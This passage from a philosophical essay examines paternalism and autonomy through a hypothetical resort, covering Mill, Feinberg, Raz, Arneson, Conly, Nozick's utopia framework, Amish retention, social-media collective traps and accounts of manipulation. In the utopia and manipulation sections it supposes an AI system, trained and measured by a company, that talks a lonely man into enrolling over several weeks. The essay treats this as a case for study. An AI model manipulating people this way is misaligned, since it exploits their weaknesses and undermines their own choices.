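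In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall takes from Feinberg a distinction that explains why people disagree about such cases. A person may have chosen her life autonomously without living autonomously now. Mill ran into this problem when he called the polygamous marriages of Mormons in his day a form of chains for women but admitted that they entered them as voluntarily as other women entered other marriages. Wall thinks that if autonomy makes a life go better, it must be autonomy that continues over time, so there must be some limit to what a person can sign away. Ordinary marriages also restrict the future, but they leave enough choices open. Feinberg saw autonomy as a right to decide, so he let people give up almost all of their later freedom if they did so voluntarily enough. He could therefore demand very strong evidence that someone entering a permanent world was doing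 so voluntarily, but he could not refuse her altogether.

### Raz on choosing what is worthless

Joseph Raz was a liberal who thought governments should help people to live well, a position known as perfectionism. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that people need autonomy in modern societies, and that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options and independence from coercion and manipulation. But he added a condition, which Wall quotes: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." On this view, if the resort is worthless, the guest's free choice of it adds nothing to the value of her life there, and a government has no reason to keep the resort open for the sake of people's autonomy.

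Raz also held that governments may get rid of repugnant options, but his view of coercion kept him from supporting a ban on every worthless way of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006), he thought that coercing people expresses domination and disrespect, and that criminal penalties attack a person's autonomy as a whole, since a prisoner loses good options along with bad ones. He therefore arrived at a version of Mill's harm principle from a very different starting point. On his view, a government could support orchestras and evening classes, or refuse the resort a subsidy, but it couldn't imprison people for moving there.

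This protection is less secure than it looks, because not all coercion removes as many options as prison does. The encyclopedia describes Jermaine Pennant, a footballer who played in a top-division English match while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving. He evidently still had valuable options. A small fine for smoking might cost a smoker less than today's tobacco taxes. Raz answered that, by social convention, coercion has come to express contempt even when it does little damage. But then it is hard to explain why a small fine would express contempt when it is for a worthless activity but not when it is for a harmful one.

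The claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good is also open to doubt. Wall accepts it for a man who spends his days splitting pebbles, but he thinks bad options sometimes matter. His example is the painter Paul Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's telling abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. That was wrong, but Wall thinks having the opportunity was important to Gauguin's leading his own life. A person can also exercise autonomy by turning down a worthless option. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) likewise concludes that Raz's claims about autonomy and bad options are too strong.

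Unlike splitting pebbles, life at the resort offers friendship, safety and enjoyment, and autonomy doesn't lose its value just because someone chooses less than the best. Raz's argument would apply to the resort only if life there were nearly worthless, which few objective list theorists would say.

Liberals reply that people disagree about which ways of life are worthless, and that whoever holds power will decide. Mill noted that Muslims of his time were sincerely disgusted by people eating pork, and that most Spaniards thought Protestant worship insulted God. If a majority may suppress what it believes is worthless, a Muslim majority could ban pork and the Spanish majority could ban Protestant worship. A perfectionist can answer that some cases are clear, and that every government that funds a museum has already judged what is valuable. This answer works better for subsidies than for bans.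 Someone who gets no public money for her way of life can usually still live it, so if officials are wrong about its value, she loses much less than she would under a ban.

### Arneson on bad choosers and wasted lives

Richard Arneson once defended a near-absolute ban on paternalism, but later became one of the main critics of that position. He now argues that any right can give way if the consequences of upholding it are bad enough. A law requiring seat belts barely affects a driver's control over her life, whereas a religious government that dictates every important choice takes away nearly all of it. Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to insist on a person's right when the interference is slight and the good at stake for her is enormous.

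Arneson's main example is Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself after a disappointment. Perhaps his partner has left him, or somebody else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from the animal shelter. Tom is sane and well informed, and he knows he would get over it but isn't interested in doing so. Feinberg's principles imply that the criminal law must not interfere, and apparently that nobody else may restrain him by force either. Arneson thinks this shows that something is badly wrong with the principles. In his view, people have a duty not to waste the opportunity that a life gives them, and Tom would be throwing his away for no good reason.

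Arneson also asks who gains from a rule against paternalism. Some people choose well because of talents and an upbringing they did nothing to earn, and others choose badly through no fault of their own. Rules that stop people from harming themselves mostly help bad choosers, who tend to have worse lives already. Arneson suggests that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". Giving extra weight to people who are worse off strengthens the case for a ban. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, if the losses of the 200 count twice, a ban does more good than harm once they stand to lose two units each instead of four.

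This is the most serious challenge to the liberal view, because it does not depend on a narrow idea of what a good life contains. Mill answered that society has all of childhood to teach people to choose sensibly, and has itself to blame if it fails, but this doesn't help an adult whom society has failed. A better reply is that a law can't single out the people who would choose badly, so a ban on the resort would also keep out the 800 people who were right to go.

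Liberals also argue that there is value in making one's own mistakes. David Enoch holds that autonomy itself makes a life better, other things being equal. Someone whose family blocks every poor decision may end up more comfortable, but her life will be less her own, and she may never learn what she wants. Arneson agrees that autonomy is an important part of a good life, but thinks that a "hard coercive shove" away from disaster can still leave a person better off. He is surely right about Tom, who would not survive to learn from his mistake, but the guest could learn from hers as long as she can leave.

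Arneson allows that coercion might be justified when someone is egregiously wasting her life, but thinks it would be wrong when she merely falls somewhat short. He also lets people meet their duty by doing some good for others. A woman who lives idly and happily among friends, and perhaps sends her sister money, is not an egregious case.

### Conly on people's own aims

The philosopher Sarah Conly gives a different argument in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She accepts people's own aims but argues that they are bad at choosing the means to them, because they give too much weight to the present and assume that risks apply mainly to others. A smoker may keep smoking even though he cares far more about living to see his grandchildren than about cigarettes. Conly would have the state ban cigarettes and some other harmful products, provided that the ban serves people's own long-term aims, that it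 works, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and that no less burdensome measure would work as well. She thinks forbidding something is more honest than exploiting the same weaknesses to steer people away from it.

Her argument could apply to some applicants to the resort. Suppose a man wants to move in to finish a novel, and the records show that almost nobody who arrived with such a plan ever wrote a page. Keeping him out might serve his aim better than letting him in. The argument wouldn't apply to the informed guest if, after reflection, she wants an easy and entertaining life.

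Conly's argument works best when a person's aims stay the same. The smoker wants to be healthy before and after he quits. But the novelist may stop caring about his novel after a year of parties, and the resort would then frustrate the aims he arrived with while serving the ones he has now. Conly's rule must therefore also specify which aims count.

The usual liberal worry about coercive paternalism is that officials will misuse it. They have biases, careers and political allies, and may conclude that the lives they dislike are the ones that defeat people's aims. Mill thought the strongest reason for limiting government was the danger of giving it unnecessary power. He was writing about public ownership of railways and banks, and an office that decided which communities adults may join would be more dangerous still. Conly can reply that her conditions already count abuse against a policy.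 That is a fair defence of a ban on cigarettes, which gives officials little discretion. An office that licensed worlds would have a great deal, so monasteries and unpopular sects would have reason to fear it.

### The informed guest, with and without a way back

Suppose first that the guest can leave the resort whenever she likes, with a refund for the years she hasn't used and some help finding work. Mill and Feinberg would forbid anyone to stop her from living there. Raz would not allow a criminal ban, and Conly would have no reason for one unless the resort defeats the guest's own aims. Arneson would allow force in principle, but not against a contented resident with friends. So although these philosophers disagree deeply about paternalism, they should all agree not to interfere.

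They could still disagree about how far her friends may go in trying to change her mind. Mill wanted people to press advice on each other even when it was unwelcome. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025) agree with the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi that interfering in someone's transformative choice is justified much less often than people think, and they count trying to persuade someone rationally as interference. It seems reasonable for friends to make sure the guest has heard their objections, but repeating them every evening for a month would show less respect for her decision.

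Suppose the resort is on an island from which nobody can return. Mill would have the courts refuse to enforce any contract of servitude there, but his principles don't settle whether anyone may stop the ship. Feinberg would ask for a longer trial and perhaps a wait of a year or more, then let her sail. Raz would have more reason to intervene than before, since the voyage destroys valuable options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who sometimes accept harm to oneself as a ground for coercion. Arneson and Conly would decide by how badly the voyage is likely to turn out, which Arneson would judge by an objective standard and Conly by the travellers' own standards.

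The argument from knowledge protects the guest much less here. Even if four out of five travellers are right to go, the fifth may be miserable for forty years with no remedy, and the expected losses could justify a ban. Anyone who still thinks the guest should be free to sail has to rely on her right to run her own life. A long trial and a waiting period seem better than a ban, because they would turn back many who would regret going and still let the most determined go. They can't protect someone whose feelings change only after ten years on the island.

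The original resort falls between these two cases, because its residents are free to leave but few could easily start again elsewhere. Requiring the company to refund unused years would make leaving easier without keeping anyone out. Mill could accept such a rule, since it restricts the seller's terms and not the guest's choice.

None of these philosophers gives the guest a general claim to other people's help. Feinberg's right protects her from force, so the law may not punish the resort's owners merely for taking her in, but taxpayers may refuse to fund it. Mill treated government help as a separate question from liberty. He was wary of it because he thought people usually manage their own affairs better and learn from doing so. Raz would have the government spend its money on more valuable options. Arneson's and Conly's arguments would support helping her only if the move is likely to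 turn out well. If she can't return, people have another reason not to help, because a shipowner who takes her to the island would share responsibility for any mistake, and nobody could correct it.

They would also draw different conclusions about her welfare from her choice. Feinberg thought that what is good for a person depends mostly on what she most deeply wants, so he would treat an informed choice as strong evidence of what is good for her. For Conly, it is better evidence of the guest's aims than of how to achieve them. Raz and Arneson would take it to show what she believes is worthwhile, and she may be wrong. On Mill's view, the evidence depends on whether she can leave. If she is free to go and stays another year, that is a further sign the life is at least bearable for her. On the island she can't leave, so her staying would not be evidence of this.

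## Choosing a world alone and choosing one together

Mill held that a person's staying somewhere is evidence about her life there only if she is free to leave. Robert Nozick based a theory of the ideal society on a stronger version of this idea. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, he asked which worlds people would stay in if they could leave for any other world they could imagine.

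### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick thought that the best world for one person is rarely the best for another, yet a utopia should be the best world for everybody in it. To find out what such a world would be like, he imagined the following process:

1. A person imagines a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants she likes, and it comes into existence.
2. Every rational inhabitant has the same power. Each may stay, or leave for a world of their own imagining.
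3. If some of them leave, the world goes on without them, and its creator may abandon it and try again.
4. The process ends when people reach worlds that all the inhabitants choose to stay in. Nozick calls these worlds stable.

In a stable world, no inhabitant can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last. The condition about lasting rules out worlds that suit one person at everyone else's expense. Someone might like to be an absolute monarch, but her subjects would leave for a copy of that world without her. More generally, a world is unstable if some group of its inhabitants would all be better off by themselves.

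By the same reasoning, there are limits to what people can demand from each other. A group will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up. If they offer her much less than she is worth to them, a rival group can offer more. Nozick concluded that each person would receive roughly what their presence contributes, as workers do in economic models of a competitive labour market, unless everyone in a world preferred another rule, such as equal shares.

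Nozick did not prove that a stable world exists. Suppose a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of goods and divides them equally. Each member gets *n* units, so everyone does better in a larger community, and people keep leaving for larger ones.

The process also has a loophole, because a creator could imagine inhabitants who want more than anything to live in her world as her slaves. They would never leave, so the world would be stable. Nozick therefore forbade creators to describe a world so that it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live in it or to obey a particular person. A creator could still give the inhabitants a childhood that she knew would produce those wants, so he forbade that too. Without these rules, every world could be trivially stable, and people's staying would show only what the creator had made them want.

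In real life, the closest thing to this process is a society with many communities that people can found, leave, and join if the members accept them. Nozick called this arrangement the framework and identified it with a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. The communities inside it can be as strict as their members like. For example, one may share all its income and another may ban certain books.

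Nozick argues, in part, that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. He asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha living in the same utopia. He also argues that even if one kind of community were best for everybody, nobody could design it in advance. People would have to try many kinds and abandon or modify the ones they disliked. He calls this process a filter and thinks it requires much less knowledge than designing the best community would.

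### What staying shows in real life

In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader examines how much of this argument applies to real communities. In Nozick's imaginary process, moving is no burden and nobody can hold anyone back. Real people may stay in a community because someone forces them to or because moving is too great a burden. Bader therefore concludes that a lasting community is the best one for its members only if it would still last without coercion and with no burden on moving. He adds that people might also stay in a community they don't think is best because they lack willpower, wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or can't coordinate a move with others.

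By this standard, the original resort's low departure rate is weak evidence in its favour, because few residents could easily start again elsewhere. If the company refunded unused years and people still stayed, that would be stronger evidence.

Refunds would not help with Bader's other main objection, which is about how people form their preferences. Stability depends only on whether people's communities match their present preferences, so a community could become stable by brainwashing or killing its unhappy members. Bader grants that most people would rather live in a world where nobody brainwashes them. But people who have been brainwashed no longer want to join a different community, and that is the only preference Nozick's test counts.

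Nozick would reply that killing people, or seizing them to brainwash them, violates their rights. But he wanted the argument about utopia to work without his theory of rights, so that readers who rejected the theory could still accept the framework. An appeal to rights also would not cover many influences, such as advertising, upbringing and flattery, that can change what people want without force.

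The framework needs a real-life counterpart to the rule against creators choosing people's preferences. A literal version would forbid knowingly influencing someone to want to stay. The company that trained an AI system to enrol the persuaded guest would break this rule, since it measured the system's success and so knew that the persuasion worked. But so would most parents, who know that children often come to prefer the way of life they grow up in. A creator in Nozick's story can imagine different people instead, whereas nobody can raise a child without affecting what the child wants.

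A narrower rule would forbid the people who run a community from shaping its members' wants *in order to* keep them there. It would still cover the company, but not parents who are just passing on what they believe. It would be hard to apply to parents who teach their faith partly in the hope that their children will never leave it.

Nozick proposed something weaker. He recognised that some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of other communities, and he thought that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives. He also saw that a strict community might not want its young people to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and he left that conflict unresolved. For adults, he rejected compulsory information programmes and waiting periods as paternalistic. His framework therefore has only an incomplete rule about what people know. Because it has no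 rule about what others may lead them to want, it would not help the advertised guest, who may have her facts right.

Bader mentions in passing that filling the imagined worlds with people at random would be a simpler way to close the loophole. This suggests a rough test for real communities, which is whether people who grew up elsewhere would also choose to stay after living there for a while. Informed guests who stay on at the resort are better evidence in the resort's favor than contented natives are. The test is harsh because a newcomer may lack the language, faith or old friendships that make life good for a native. A community that fails it may still be good for people born there, but their staying does not establish that.

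The missing rule also weakens the argument from filtering. Trying out many communities identifies the good ones only if people tend to leave the bad ones. If communities can shape what their members want, the ones that last will include those best at keeping people, whether or not they are good places to live.

### The right to leave

Nozick wanted a central authority to enforce each person's right to leave a community, but he admitted the details would be messy. A community may have paid for a young woman's training because she agreed to use her skills there. She may have children or debts, and it isn't obvious what property she can take with her. Communities also change after people join. Nozick conceded that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better answer than "If you don't like it here, leave" for someone who has spent half her life in a place. He proposed that people write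 compensation for such changes into their contracts when they join.

He also thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery, which Mill had denied. Bader points out that this fits badly with the argument about utopia. A person whose contract holds her in a community she has come to hate is not living in the best world for her. If the framework is meant to let people live where they most want to, it has to let her leave.

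The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies even more heavily on the right to leave. He argues that cultural and religious groups may run their own affairs, even in ways liberals dislike, as long as their members are free to leave and a wider society will take them in. On his view, having a lot to lose by leaving may affect what a person decides, but it doesn't make her less free to decide. His position has the advantage that officials don't need the power to judge which ways of life are worthwhile, which Mill had good reasons to fear.

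Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the right to leave is often worth least to the people who most need it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to think of themselves as subordinate. A woman raised this way may have no realistic means of living elsewhere. Since nobody expects her to leave, she has little influence over how the group treats her. Okin also thought it unjust to make women choose between putting up with mistreatment and losing their whole community.

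Kukathas is right that a community isn't necessarily doing anything wrong when its members would lose a great deal by leaving. That is true of any community where people have close friends, so no affectionate community could meet Bader's standard of costless movement. But sometimes others impose losses to stop people from leaving. Someone who leaves will ordinarily miss her sister, but if the group orders the sister never to speak to anyone who leaves, it is using their separation as a penalty. Okin's objection also applies when nobody intends to trap anyone, because a girl who never learned to handle money is stuck whatever her parents intended.

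### Schooling and staying among the Amish

The standard example in this debate is the Amish, a Christian group in North America who reject car ownership, the internet and higher education. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers, two of them Amish and one from a related church, stopped sending their children after the eighth grade because they believed high school was contrary to their religion. Their communities trained teenagers for farm and household work instead. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the fathers.

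Some of the judges were uneasy about what the ruling meant for the children. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case much closer than the Chief Justice did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, he observed that many Amish children leave the faith as adults and must then manage in ordinary society. Justice William O. Douglas disagreed with part of the ruling because he thought the children's own wishes should count.

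White's observation matters more for the right to leave. A former member with eight years of schooling has to compete for work with people who have twelve. Two more years at school would also have shown the children something of how other people live, which is what Nozick wanted for every child. The parents could answer that a high school has its own ideas of success, so it is not a neutral place to survey the alternatives, and that the children would have spent most of the day there at an age when people are easily influenced. They were right, but an outside influence can still be useful to a child whose other influences all encourage the same way of life.

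In an interview published by Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay Amish. His study used records of more than 263,000 people, about nine-tenths of the Amish population. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* reports that 85 per cent or more of young people typically join the church.

In one respect, these figures are better evidence than the low rate of departure from the resort. Amish people join the church by being baptised when they are old enough to decide, so staying requires a deliberate act. The severe penalty for leaving applies only after baptism. According to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, members who leave are shunned, which means that church and family cut off communication with them. A young person with doubts therefore has a strong reason to leave before baptism.

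Amish teenagers also face pressure before baptism, though it is gentler. The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return* describes one very conservative Amish group in which the family of a teenager who moves out keeps setting a place for him at every meal. The article also quotes the anthropologist Lawrence Greksa as saying that up to half of Amish young people were leaving fifty years earlier. If that is right, the proportion who stay has risen a great deal in two generations. This may be because Amish life has become more attractive or because the outside world has become harder to enter with only eight years of school, but the proportion alone doesn't show which.

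Few outsiders join the Amish. Anderson found only 154 who had done so in the past seventy or eighty years, and Elizabethtown College puts the number at several dozen. The Amish don't turn people away, although newcomers have many customs to learn. Still, the Amish way of life keeps about 85 per cent of the people raised in it and attracts almost nobody else, so it does badly on the test suggested by Bader's random populations. Upbringing must explain much of the difference. An Amish childhood may teach people to appreciate something that outsiders overlook, or it may stop them from missing things that outsiders enjoy, and the figures are compatible with both.

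### When people choose a world they would rather not have

Besides force, ignorance and upbringing, the problem of coordination on Bader's list can keep people in worlds that they don't think best. It arises when a person's options depend on what everyone else has chosen. Well-informed adults can then each make a sensible choice and still end up together in a world that most of them would reject.

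In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for product market traps in social media. A product is a trap in their sense if a person is better off using it than giving it up while others carry on, but would be better off still if nobody used it. Economists usually measure only how much she would lose by giving it up alone. This measure is misleading if other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain, because it counts avoiding that harm as a benefit of the product that caused it.

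The experiment involved more than 1,000 students at American colleges. Bursztyn and colleagues first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, they asked users to choose between leaving things as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including their own. The others would be paid just enough to accept this, so users had little reason to worry about harming them. Students knew that the researchers might carry out some of these choices for real money. A separate group answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, whose non-users rarely feel left out.

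| | TikTok users | Instagram users | Maps users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Average payment needed when other participants have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average payment needed for all participants to leave together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% | 5% |

A minus sign means that users would pay for the shared break. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform on her own but would have paid $24 to have everyone leave, including herself.

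The averages give a simple model of one student's position, in which a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to her. A campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24. If she alone left, she would be $55 worse off, at −$79. If she were the only one still using TikTok, the campus would be worth $39 to her.

| | The others use TikTok | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
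| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off using TikTok. But if everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −$24 when they could have had $0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. The estimate of −$79 is plausible, because students who didn't use TikTok said they would pay $65 on average to have the others leave. A simple agreement to quit might not last, since the $39 in the table would give each student a reason to go back.

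When users who wanted a world without the app explained why they still used it, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out. Some also blamed habit or poor self-control, which a trap would not explain.

### How strong the evidence is

Users wanted to keep Maps for everyone, so the questions don't automatically produce a wish to get rid of things. But the value they placed on Maps fell from $49 when they considered leaving alone to $17 when they considered everyone leaving. Exclusion can hardly explain the drop. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people dislike large technology companies or other people's use of their phones.

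If the whole $32 came from such attitudes or from the way the questions worked, adding it back would raise the average value of keeping the app for everyone from −$24 to about $8 for TikTok, and from −$6 to about $26 for Instagram. The average user would then be glad that the apps exist. This correction is crude, particularly for TikTok, which the researchers studied in a separate survey. Even so, the finding that the average user would be better off without these apps is less secure than the finding that leaving together is much less costly than leaving alone. The value of Instagram fell by about $21 more than the value of Maps, a statistically significant difference.

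People's choices about money also don't match their stated wishes very well. Sixty per cent of TikTok users preferred the shared break even without being paid for it, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, so it would be wrong to say that 60 per cent reject a world that contains the app. Many students may like the idea of a month off with their friends without wanting to abolish TikTok for good. For Instagram the difference runs the other way, with 46 per cent preferring the break and 57 per cent preferring a world without the app.

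The shared break never took place. It required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and no university came close enough for the researchers to run it. On average, Instagram and Maps participants put the chance of the break happening at about 45 per cent, so many may have treated the question as partly hypothetical. The sample is also selective. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and about seven in ten users in the final sample were women. People who can't imagine a month without an app are likely to refuse a study that might take it away. But 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram, so selection doesn't account for the whole result.

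Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that college students don't represent all users, and that the size of the effect probably differs for children and older adults. Other products show signs of similar traps. In a survey of 500 Americans that accompanied the experiment, 44 per cent of people who owned a luxury brand's products said they would prefer a world without that brand, and 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. People gave up nothing by answering this way, so their answers are weaker evidence than the choices about money.

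### Deferring to choices that depend on each other

If a student keeps TikTok because her friends are on it, her choice is good evidence that she would rather be on it than be left out, but poor evidence that she prefers a campus with TikTok to one without it, because nobody offered her that choice.

People could enter the resort in the same way. In one of the experience machine surveys, more people agreed to enter the machine when their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Suppose the young people of a village move to the resort one after another. The first go because they like beaches and parties. The last is a woman who likes neither, but everyone she knows has left and the village café has closed. She is well informed, nobody has manipulated her, and moving is her best option. Others should let her go, but they would be wrong to conclude that she wanted the village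 to end up empty.

In Nozick's imaginary process she could create a copy of the old village with all her friends in it, and they would stay if they preferred it too. Real people can't take each other along, but they can sometimes agree on rules. Nozick allowed a community to require its members to accept a restriction, and to refuse exemptions to those who want to stay. A commune that shares all its income would become a different kind of place if the highest earners could opt out. A new college could similarly admit only students who agreed to stay off social media. The Amish already have such rules about cars and the internet. Someone who gives up her car alone in a suburb may be stranded, but if her neighbours give theirs up too, she still has people to visit within reach of a horse and buggy.

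This is a good reason to tolerate communities that are much stricter than most people would like. Some ways of life are available only to people who bind themselves together. But a community that depends on everyone taking part also has a motive to make leaving difficult. Bader describes an association that would collapse without one member, who would rather be somewhere else. If all that mattered were how many people got the world they most want, there would be a reason to force her to stay, since many would get theirs at the expense of one. Nozick could object that she has a right to leave, but then his case for the framework would depend on the theory of rights that he had tried to do without.

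A rule for an existing campus raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Forty per cent of the TikTok users did not choose the shared break when no payment was on offer. In the experiment they would have received enough money to make up for losing the app, but an ordinary ban would take it away for the benefit of the others. A new college that announced its rule in advance would take nothing from anyone, because students who wanted TikTok could go elsewhere.

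## How manipulation differs from persuasion, and what it does to a choice

The last woman in the village moved to the resort because everyone she knew had gone, and nobody tried to talk her into it. The persuaded guest signed up after an AI system had spent weeks talking to him about his loneliness. Most people would say the system manipulated him, and would take his choice less seriously as a result. Whether they should depends on what manipulation is and what it damages.

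### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

People influence each other in many ways that are neither honest argument nor force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt and making someone doubt her own judgment. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes such tactics from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work later in summer. She can persuade them by offering overtime pay, or by pointing out that customers shop later on long evenings, so they would earn more commission. Both openly give the staff a reason and leave the decision to them. She can coerce them by threatening to sack them or holding a gun to their heads, which leaves them only one acceptable option, though they still understand what is happening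 and why they are giving in. If she makes the same threats but has no power to sack anyone, or the gun is a convincing fake, she is manipulating them, because they misunderstand their own situation.

Honest persuaders also care whether their reasons are good. A manager who learned that customers don't shop later would drop the argument. But the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that for a manipulator, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one."

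### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) calls an influence manipulative if it does too little to engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. A case he describes in *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) fits this definition. A doctor tells a patient that a drug will halve her yearly risk of a stroke. He knows she would be less likely to take it if he said the risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. His statement is true, but he has phrased it to alarm her rather than to help her think.

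Sunstein admits that his definitions don't fit every case. Talking to an adult as if she were a child doesn't respect her capacity to deliberate, but it isn't necessarily manipulation. A seducer who fakes affection is manipulating someone, even though people don't usually fall in love by deliberating. Susser and colleagues add that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's earlier definition brings in a moral judgment. Suppose the police use a hidden trick to make a kidnapper release a child. If they are right to do it, they presumably engage his powers of reflection as much as they owe him, so by this definition they don't manipulate him, even though they plainly do.

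The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defines manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should attend most to what matters most to the choice they face. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of such standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does by giving Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's original version they are the manipulator's own, so a preacher who frightens people with a hell he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating them. Sunstein prefers an objective standard.

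Nagging and peer pressure are harder for Noggle to explain. A boy whose friends tease him until he smokes may know that smoking is bad for him. In 2025 Noggle answered that manipulative pressure also works through a mistake, because the target acts against his better judgment. This fits the boy, but it may not fit a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, since the parent may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the price of the phone.

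Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. In their view, manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and they are more dangerous when they target one person's particular weaknesses. Their clearest case comes from a 2017 newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document, which described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target people this way. A teenager who saw such an advertisement would not know why it had appeared then.

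Guilt trips are the usual counterexample, because the target can often see what is going on. Sunstein's grandmother once tried to get his mother to visit by saying, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated, though she wasn't fooled. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure of this kind is never manipulation. They say it is coercion if the target can't resist it. If she could have resisted but gave in, she acted on a bad reason and the decision was still hers. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because if Sunstein's mother had given in and visited, few people would say that his grandmother had coerced her, and most would still say that she had manipulated her.

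Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account explains nagging and emotional blackmail well. It can't explain Iago, who misleads Othello by planting a handkerchief and puts no pressure on him. It also needs a way to exclude ordinary incentives, since overtime pay puts a little pressure on staff who would rather go home. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore present it as one form of manipulation among several.

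Perhaps no definition covers everything that people call manipulation. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests asking instead which feature of an influence is troubling and whether that feature makes it wrong. This approach is more useful for deciding when to defer to a choice, because a lie, a hidden purpose and a guilt trip damage a choice in different ways. Someone who believes a lie about the resort may not get what she thought she was choosing, whereas a person who gives in to her grandmother knows what she is getting but wishes she had said no.

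### Nudges and teaching

A nudge, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word, is a way of arranging options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging her customers. A surgeon who tells patients that 90 per cent survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, is also nudging them, since some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. Critics object that nudges take advantage of people's biases instead of giving them reasons, according to The Philosophers' Magazine.

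Defenders of nudges point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

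Susser and colleagues think a nudge is manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. By this test, nutrition labels are clearly not manipulative. They are less sure about Minnesota, which tried to shame people into paying their taxes by telling citizens that 90 per cent of them paid, because taxpayers may not have seen the purpose of the message. Sunstein sees nothing manipulative in truthful information about what other people do. He also accepts automatic enrolment in a pension or a green energy plan as long as people can easily opt out. He is more critical of social media companies whose default settings give each user whatever keeps them online longest, because many users would choose something else if they thought about it.

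The same nudge can be trivial when someone is choosing a product and serious when they are choosing a world to live in. A shop that ticks the box for an extended warranty may cost an inattentive customer twenty pounds. If the resort's form had lifetime residence already ticked, an inattentive applicant could lose most of her savings, so "easy to opt out" would have to mean much more than being able to untick a box.

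Teachers influence people even more deeply than nudges do, often before their pupils can judge what they are learning. Good teaching differs from manipulation because it makes pupils better at judging for themselves, including judging their teachers. A good teacher could also tell her class what she is trying to do and still succeed. But teaching and manipulation can mix. If a teacher tricks a reluctant student into taking an excellent course that later opens up several careers for the student, the trick is still manipulation.

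### Why a manipulated choice might count for less

Many people think that others need not defer to a choice if manipulation lies behind it. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Manipulation produced the person's choice.
2. A choice that manipulation produced is not fully the person's own, or it tells others little about what is good for her.
3. People should defer to someone's choice because it is her own and because it tells them something about her good.
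4. So a manipulated choice has a weaker claim to deference.

The "or" in the second step matters. If a choice is fully a person's own but others can learn little from it about what is good for her, they have lost only one of their reasons to defer to it.

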